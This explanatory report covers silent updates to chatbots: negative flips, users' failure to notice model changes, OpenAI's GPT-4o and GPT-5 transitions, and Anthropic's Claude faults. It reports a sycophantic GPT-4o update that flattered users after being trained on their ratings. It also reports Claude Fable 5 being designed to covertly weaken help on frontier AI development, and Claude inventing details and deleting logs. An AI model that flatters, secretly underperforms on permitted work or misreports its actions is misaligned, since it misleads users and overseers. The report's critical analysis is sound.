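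*MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates above 60% for some combinations of language model update and task, with more flips where the new model was only slightly more accurate. Some of these flips are less serious than they sound. Summaries have no single right answer, so the researchers scored each one by its word overlap with a reference summary, and a small drop in that score could count as a flip. They also trained compatibility adapters, small additions to the new model, which reduced negative flips while mostly preserving the update's gains.

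*FlipGuard* (2024) extends the idea to preference tuning, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. It counts a negative flip when a separate scoring model rates the new answer worse than the old one by more than a small margin. Training then pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour only in those cases, so it can still improve elsewhere. This works for open-ended answers, but it depends on how well the scoring model reflects what users want.

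Sheng and Lu studied real updates to openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a test of 164 programming problems, each update turned between 10 and 17 correct solutions into wrong ones. The old models had solved at most 125 of the problems, so each update broke at least 8% of the working solutions.

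They then looked for signs that could identify these cases in advance. The new model's own confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No sign worked best for every update. The researchers also tested sending risky questions to the old model. This could protect users' habits, but the developer would have to keep the old model running.

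Sheng and Lu switched off the usual random variation in chatbots' answers and used one answer per question from each model. They cite a 2026 study by Cacioli, who argued for asking each question repeatedly to separate real changes from random variation.

### Whether people notice a silent change

These methods count a model's errors, but the harm from an error also depends on whether people notice that the model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person examined eight lists of search results from a facial recognition system. Unknown to them, the system chose at random for each search between a 2017 model and a more accurate one from 2021. After each search, they judged whether the system had used the same model as in the previous search.

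Participants were right about whether the model had changed in 49% of cases, about as good as guessing. The researchers point out that participants did better when the model had changed (57% right) than when it had not (38%). Participants therefore reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and 62% of the cases where there was none, so their reports contained almost no useful information. This was true even though they could see the number of possible matches, which averaged 378 with the old model and only 20 with the new one.

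They did respond to the quality of the results. Without knowing which model was which, they rated the new one's accuracy at 34 and the old one's at 18, on a scale from −100 to 100. They found 63% of the true matches on their lists with the new model and 56% with the old one. This small gain understates the new model's advantage, because it does not count matches that the old model had failed to list. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model.

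*Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes experiments in which participants used an AI adviser to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would fail to repay. An update changed the reasons the adviser gave but not its recommendations. Participants noticed the change, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that it affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where participants had some knowledge of their own, they reported more trust if the new explanations fitted that knowledge better, and less if they fitted it worse. A developer who surveys users after an update may therefore find a change in trust without any change in how much they rely on the system.

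### Whether telling people helps

Bansal and colleagues doubted that developers could solve the problem by retraining users. Updates may come too often, they can change a model's behaviour in many places at once, and often nobody can summarise the changes in a way people understand. Differences training in aviation depends on such a summary.

A notice without details could even make things worse. Suppose the user in the 100-case example learns only that her adviser has changed, and responds by working out every case herself. She earns nothing, whereas she would have earned 200 cents by carrying on as before. To gain from a notice, she needs to know which cases to check.

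Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photographs to compare its old facial recognition model with one labelled only as new. Over two weeks, the users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. They formed conflicting theories about the difference. One thought the new model read words written on the photographs, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. The users knew the model had changed, but the label didn't give them an accurate idea of how.

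Showing people the difference between the old and new versions can work better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analyses results from 280 people who trained a simple software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers then offered an updated agent. They warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group received only a text notice, and the agent changed automatically. The other groups could reject the update after watching the old and new agents side by side on the grid they had just used, on a random grid, or on one chosen to show the largest difference in score.

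When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the largest difference rejected it 73% of the time. Those who saw the familiar grid rejected it only 42% of the time, accepting most of the harmful updates despite the warning. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so a developer who tested notices by asking users whether they liked them could easily choose the less useful kind.

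The final agents of people who saw the largest difference also scored higher than those of people who received only text, 9.8 points against 8.1. This comparison is less fair, because the text-only group could not reject bad updates. Every group received some notice, so the experiment cannot show whether a plain notice is better than none. The researchers could find the most revealing grid because they had an exact scoring rule for the agent. To do the same for a chatbot, its developer would need to know which tasks users care about and which answers users would consider worse.

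Solomon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pareek and others, who found that simply telling people about an update can help repair trust after an AI system fails. This is useful if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise it may encourage people to rely on the system when they should not.

### Habits outside the laboratory

These experiments gave people little time to form habits. Box-game workers had 75 boxes, and the face-recognition participants had eight searches. Newer experiments are also short. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) tracked how 240 people revised their expectations of an AI over ten decisions in each of three kinds of task. A pilot or an office worker may have used the same system for years, and it is unclear whether long practice makes a change easier to notice or a habit harder to break.

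Chat records offer some evidence about longer use. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 people and ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Within a handful of conversations, users settled into their own ways of phrasing requests, and they kept returning to them. When people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their phrasing again, which suggests that people reconsider their habits when they know the model is different. But these users chose to switch, through a separate entrance on the website, so people whose model changes without warning may behave differently.

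Feedback is another important difference. Workers in the box game found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, so they could learn the new pattern. Chatbot users often don't get this feedback, so their habits could stay out of date much longer, but none of these experiments measured this.

People may also have no settled list of questions on which they trust a chatbot. In interviews for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), users switched between ideas of what a language model is, even within one conversation. One researcher thought of the model as a calculator when using it in research, because treating it as an independent collaborator would have broken academic norms. If a user's mental model changes from task to task, it is hard to say whether an update is compatible with it.

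A change can also be important without turning right answers into wrong ones. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a month of daily tests during which the French company Mistral happened to change its chatbot. On 27 September, the chatbot's "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat", and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. Mistral had announced that it was moving accounts to a new version in stages, but did not say which model the new "Think" setting used.

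The chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence in those judgments fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Its comments on the actions became almost three times as long. Both sets of answers could be reasonable, so a test for negative flips would not have detected the change. But someone who asked the same question before and after the change would probably have received a noticeably more cautious opinion the second time.

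## Changes to ChatGPT since 2025

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT many times since the start of 2025, and its posts and release notes record what it told users and when. Some of the most disruptive changes affected ChatGPT's personality or which model answered a request.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-4o would be better at deciding when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics. OpenAI also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which it hoped would make the model more proactive and intuitive.

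The new version turned out to be sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI blamed the way it had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal could reward agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic answers as tailored to look better to the people who rate them without being better.

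The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later described as the wrong call. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it checked whether the model pleased users, which training had already rewarded it for doing.

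OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No aircraft manufacturer could withdraw a change from every customer that quickly. But OpenAI had also taken only two days to release the faulty version to the public, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

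OpenAI admitted that it had not actively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce later updates "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

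OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the sycophancy in a fuller notice, because it did not know about it. Differences training for pilots likewise cannot cover unknown differences. In August 2024, OpenAI had acknowledged in its notes on another GPT-4o update that it could not say exactly how the responses had changed. Measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem, which made the 2025 promise harder to keep than it sounds.

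OpenAI's next rollback came five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, when it withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. The update, released less than a week earlier, was meant to improve the length of replies. The model release notes have an entry for its withdrawal but none for its introduction, so users who relied on them learned about the update only after it had been withdrawn.

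### GPT-5 and the missing models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Until then, paying users had chosen from a menu of models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the menu a notoriously bad design and explained that many users stayed with the default and never tried the more capable models. GPT-5 came with a router that sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

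On the same day, OpenAI began removing eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Its release notes listed the models, but they disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Businesses that used the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept their access.

The router broke almost at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 8 August that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same post, which Willison (2025) reprinted, Altman promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to show more clearly which one was answering. He did not explain how OpenAI had found the fault. People who first tried GPT-5 during the outage may have formed a low opinion of it without knowing that the router was broken.

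Users noticed on their own that the models were missing. Altman announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users. A new setting also restored some other models. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again. However, OpenAI kept the router, and free users did not get GPT-4o back.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, attributed the anger mainly to the router. Willison found that the biggest complaint on Reddit was the loss of GPT-4o, although he expected experienced users to dislike the router because it made replies less predictable. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o, which suggests that it considered the model's removal the more urgent problem.

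### Is an unseen model like an unseen mode?

Someone who asks GPT-5 a hard question may assume that the reasoning model is answering when the router has sent the question to the fast one. This resembles the mode confusion of the Asiana pilot at San Francisco, who relied on the autothrottle to maintain speed when it was in a mode that would not. The ChatGPT user may check the answer less thoroughly because they believe it was carefully reasoned.

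The comparison is weaker when it comes to learning the system's rules. An autopilot changes modes according to fixed logic, so a pilot who studies it can predict most of the changes. OpenAI adjusted its router the day after launch, so anything a user had already worked out about which requests triggered the reasoning model might no longer have been true.

Mode confusion also requires a mistaken belief about the mode. Many ChatGPT users probably have no belief about which model is answering, so they are not confused in the way a pilot is, even if they get a worse answer than they could have had. The breakdown on 7 August was a malfunction, not mode confusion in itself, although it left people with a wrong idea of what GPT-5 could do.

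A user would also learn less from knowing the model than a pilot learns from knowing the mode. A pilot who sees that the autothrottle is in hold knows that it will not add power, whereas a user who sees that the reasoning model answered knows only that the answer is more likely to be right. That still helps the user decide what to check, and the user usually has time to ask again.

### Switching models in sensitive conversations

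In autumn 2025, OpenAI began using the router for safety as well. On 2 September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected", according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the system might switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional.

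OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusions or emotional dependence. On 3 October, to protect people who showed signs of acute distress, it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, with help from mental health experts. It reported that GPT-5 Instant now handled conversations with these people as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, the router sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had chosen automatic routing or a model that did not reason, so people in distress would get a suitable answer sooner.

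Users who objected to the switching wanted the model they had selected. In some of the posts that Wu studied, users complained that OpenAI's interventions had made replies more rigid or less capable. OpenAI changed which model received the sensitive conversations but did not stop the switching.

The comparison with mode confusion is much stronger here than at the launch of GPT-5. A user who had selected GPT-4o believed that GPT-4o would answer, and the menu supported that belief even when a different model answered. US aviation rules do not accept a selector switch as an indication of the current mode for the same reason. OpenAI stated in October that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", but a user has to suspect that the model has changed before asking.

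OpenAI's safety argument for switching models is serious. A person in a crisis may be badly placed to choose the safest model, and the April update had shown that an agreeable model can encourage harmful impulses. But the argument justifies the switch more than it justifies telling users only when they ask. A label beside the reply would have disclosed the switch without removing the protection, although it might also have led some users to look for a way around it.

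### The retirement of GPT-4o

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would soon offer a version of ChatGPT whose personality could be more like GPT-4o's, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and described it as more conversational. This time it kept the previous models, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, available to paying users for three months so they could compare the old and new models and switch at their own pace. Devicebase's *updating GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1* (2025) reprints the release announcement.

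On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered the improvements in personality and creative work that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. Only paying users could, but OpenAI's figure seems to cover all users. Even 0.1% of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025 is 700,000 people.

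Fifteen days was better than August, when there was no transition, but it was hardly "plenty of notice". Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPT-5 three months ahead. Still, Altman had made clear in August that GPT-4o might not stay for good, so its users had some reason to prepare, though they had no date for its retirement.

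Version pinning did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly, and its API offered the current ChatGPT version under a name that always pointed to the latest one. OpenAI removed that option on 17 February 2026. In March 2025, it had planned to add that month's improvements to a fixed, dated version within weeks, but when Wu was writing in 2026, the most recent dated version was still from November 2024. Developers could therefore pin an older version of GPT-4o, but not the one that ChatGPT users had been trying to keep.

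### What researchers learned from users' reactions

Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. About 6% did both. One person who had used the model as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

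Lai also found that 28% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model contained language about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% in the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed". Expressions of grief and attachment showed no similar pattern. Lai concluded that forcing the change on users had turned individual complaints into a collective protest.

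This is plausible, but the posts cannot establish it. Someone who already sees a change as a violation of rights is likely to describe it as forced, so the two kinds of language could appear together whatever caused the protest. Lai acknowledged that the study could show only an association and that people may exaggerate their feelings in public posts.

Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

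Wu also counted 27,560 posts that made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain major changes, respond to users and take responsibility | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop or reverse changes to behaviour, including routing and safety restrictions | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Provide fair notice, time to move and adequate replacements | 12% |

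A post could make more than one demand. The figures suggest that these users cared about how OpenAI handled changes as well as about the model itself. However, the figures are preliminary, since Wu had checked the coding of reasons against one human researcher on a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the coding of demands. The accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a few determined people may have produced much of the total.

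*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI systems. It includes posts regardless of the writers' opinions, which avoids the bias of sampling only people who joined a campaign to save a model and were bound to dislike losing it. A language model classified the posts as positive, neutral or negative, and the paper compares periods before and after each release. After the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. Complaints about removed features, forced upgrades, worse performance and inconsistent behaviour all increased.

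Opinion partly recovered after GPT-5.1, mainly because people complained less about the previous release. New models do not always provoke a backlash. When Anthropic released Claude 4, negative posts fell by 10.5 points and positive ones rose by 5.3, helped by the wider release of its programming tool, Claude Code. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommended keeping established models available during a transition where possible. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of removing GPT-4o from the effects of the broken router and GPT-5 itself, because all three happened at about the same time. Reddit users may also be more technically minded than most ChatGPT users.

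Losing a companion can be worse when the product is built around companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison between the arrival of GPT-5 and the earlier removal of erotic roleplay from Replika, a companion app. Replika users expressed more sadness than ChatGPT users and more often wrote that they had lost their companion's personality altogether. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner they were attached to. ChatGPT users could suffer too. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) admitted to depending emotionally on GPT-4o and remembered everyone being "in shock" when it disappeared.

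People who know a model well may also perceive changes that did not happen. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined a Reddit community for people with AI companions. In about 22% of the community's discussions of models, users reported that a companion's personality had drifted even though the model version was the same. Some users may have noticed an unannounced change to the system instructions or the router, while others may have been reacting to random variation. Neither the users nor the researchers had a way to distinguish these cases.

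Users often described GPT-4o's successors as cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of GPT models using clinical assessments and concluded that their empathy had not changed. The difference users described may still have been real, because a model can be as empathetic as before by a clinical standard but lack the humour, phrasing or shared routines that a particular person valued.

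### Later changes and the promises of 2025

OpenAI continued to adjust ChatGPT's manner throughout 2026. The table lists changes from OpenAI's model release notes. The October entry comes from a reprint of those notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | What OpenAI told users to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more conversational default personality that adapts its tone better |
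| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural replies that are easier to read, with fewer long lists |
| 29 October | GPT-6, for some users | More concise and less flattering replies |

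OpenAI announced subtle changes, as it had promised after the sycophancy update. The notes are more specific than those of 2024, and a user who read them would know roughly what to look for. But they describe almost only improvements. OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, and in June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice could cause occasional changes in tone and pitch. None of the six entries in the table contains a similar warning, although OpenAI did mention in the May entry that the new model would no longer support canvas, a writing and coding tool.

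A change to GPT-5.2 Thinking shows a clearer failure. Users could choose how long this model reasoned, and on 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that people preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened Extended, the setting for more thorough reasoning. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and disclosed all of this in a note that day. The model release notes have no January entry about these changes.

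For 25 days, people who selected Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label. The change was silent, though OpenAI had not intended it. During that period, OpenAI promised in its post about retiring GPT-4o that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". The reduction would have been hard to detect, because a slightly shorter wait looks like an improvement and a less careful answer may look just as good. OpenAI did not explain how it discovered the error.

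Since GPT-4o, OpenAI has generally given more notice before retiring models. In May 2026 it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90, and in November it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model that answers a ChatGPT user still depends on their plan and how much they have used it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers got a model called Sol, while free and Go users got one called Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The update of 29 October that reduced flattery applied to free and Go users and to people who were not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it changed only the model that ChatGPT can switch to after they reach their message limit. OpenAI explained this in its announcement, which it had not done in April 2025. But a subscriber who had not read the announcement could find ChatGPT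 less flattering after reaching the limit and easily conclude that OpenAI had just changed the model.

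## Changes to Claude without a new model

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published two detailed accounts of periods when Claude's work got worse even though the model's name stayed the same. The 2025 problems came from faults in the software that runs the models, and the 2026 problems came from changes to Claude Code. Both times, users complained for weeks before they got a full explanation.

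### The faults of August 2025

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three faults overlapped in August and early September.

| Fault | Effect on answers | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation | Sonnet 4, from 5 August (repairs began on 4 September) |
| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
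| Compiler fault, also on TPUs | Claude sometimes could not choose the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 requests |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. At first, this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, a higher share because each user sends many messages. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually followed it, so one developer might have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed none.

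The compiler fault affected how Claude picks each word. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software chooses at random among the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding those words, which sometimes missed the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

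Anthropic repaired this fault by switching to an exact method. The repair could change Claude's output slightly, so Anthropic suggested that some customers readjust a setting that controls how many words Claude chooses from. Customers who had tuned their products to the old behaviour had to adapt to the repair as well.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to find by sampling, since only about eight of 1,000 test questions would reach the wrong servers. Privacy rules prevented engineers from freely reading conversations that users had not reported. Users' complaints described different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

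Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began. On 9 September, it described two of the faults on the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited users' detailed reports with helping to find them. The full account followed on 17 September. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand and that bugs alone caused these problems.

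InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, apologised on LinkedIn. It also quotes Mike Hearn, a software engineer, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Anthropic had mainly promised to make its evaluations of the model's answers more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Hearn's criticism seems fair for the compiler fault, which lay in one small operation with a known correct result, but a unit test of that operation would not have caught the misrouting.

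Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated the details but considered them "the minimum level of transparency".

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code reads, edits and runs code for developers. In March 2026, users began complaining that it had become careless and forgetful. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

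| Change | Dates | Deliberate or a bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | 4 March–7 April | Deliberate |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March–10 April | Deliberate, but a bug made it delete far too much |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Deliberate, with an effect Anthropic had not expected |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box inside Claude Code. When users complained, it added reminders that they could choose a higher setting, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic eventually restored the old default.

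The dialog box did not reach everyone. In an online discussion that April, one user said they learned of the change only after the quality of Claude's work "nosedived", which took about a day to repair. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. By the FAA's test for when reading alone is enough, the dialog box was inadequate for people doing difficult engineering work, because anyone who clicked past it got less careful code.

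The second change affected stored context. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of a recent conversation on its servers, which makes the next request cheaper to process. The copy expires if the user is away long enough, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to reduce the text that had to be processed again.

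The bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the temporary copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for employees to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

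The third change added an instruction to the system instructions for Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions, and no more than 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that this instruction had lowered scores by 3%.

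Anthropic, like OpenAI with its sycophantic update, could not have warned users about an effect it had not discovered. It now promises to test every change to Claude Code's system instructions on each model, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more employees use the same version as the public. The last measure might have helped most with the bug, because employees had been using a version that partly hid it.

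### The dispute over what users had noticed

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes her audit of 6,852 sessions, in which Claude used tools 234,760 times. Laurenzo concluded that Claude now tended to edit straight away instead of reading several files first, which led to more mistakes. She linked this to shallower reasoning.

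Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News as bcherny that Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from users since February, so their saved logs no longer contained it. A drop in logged reasoning therefore did not mean that Claude was reasoning less. This is a good objection to measuring reasoning by the amount of logged text, but it does not explain why Claude read fewer files before editing.

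The audit had another weakness. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted a version of *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* with a note that Claude had written the analysis and deleted the logs from January. Only summary data remained for that month, when, according to the note, Claude had still worked as expected.

Cherny then examined five conversations from another user, who had set the effort to high throughout. In the turns where Claude had invented details, such as a version number, it had not reasoned at all. Since February, Claude had been adjusting how long it thought about each request, and Cherny suspected that this was sometimes too short. He suggested switching this feature off, but the user tried that and reported further poor results.

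Anthropic's April report did not list this feature as a cause, so the three changes it listed may not explain every complaint. They cannot explain a decline in February, because the first took effect in March. Some people may also have noticed ordinary mistakes more after reading that Claude was getting worse.

Users were angry about the delay as well as the faults. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but in its first public replies it presented the changes as improvements users had asked for. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users accused the company of "gaslighting" them. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the report but called the month's wait "crummy". LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need information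 while a problem is happening, not weeks later.

Anthropic could have told users it was taking the reports seriously even before it found the bug. This would have helped people who were starting to doubt their own work.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but said that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. The suspicion was understandable, because lower effort does save computing power, but the published evidence is not enough to show whether it was correct.

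### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was designed to give less effective help, without telling the user, when it detected a request to help develop the most advanced language models. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card, a long technical document. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

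Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic agreed within days to make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed this but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

Unlike the Claude Code bug, the concealment was deliberate. It was also more misleading than an open refusal, because a researcher would have mistaken a weakened answer for Claude's best attempt. The system card did little to prevent this, much as two manuals had not helped the SAS crew at Gottröra.

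### Telling a changed system from a changed impression

A run of bad answers is weak evidence that a system has changed. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of a person's questions right. The chance that it gets at least three of the next ten wrong is about 7%, even if nobody has altered it. Among 1,000 such users, about 70 would have a run that bad. If they all posted about it, they could easily convince each other that the system had gotten worse. In March 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish complaints about Claude from the usual variation in feedback.

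A better method is to ask the system the same questions at two different times. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had published both versions with dates, so the researchers already knew that the models had changed.

Their most famous test was to ask whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that in the first version of the study, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March but only 2.4% in June. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become far less capable.

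Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, although neither could do the mathematics. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown a loss of ability.

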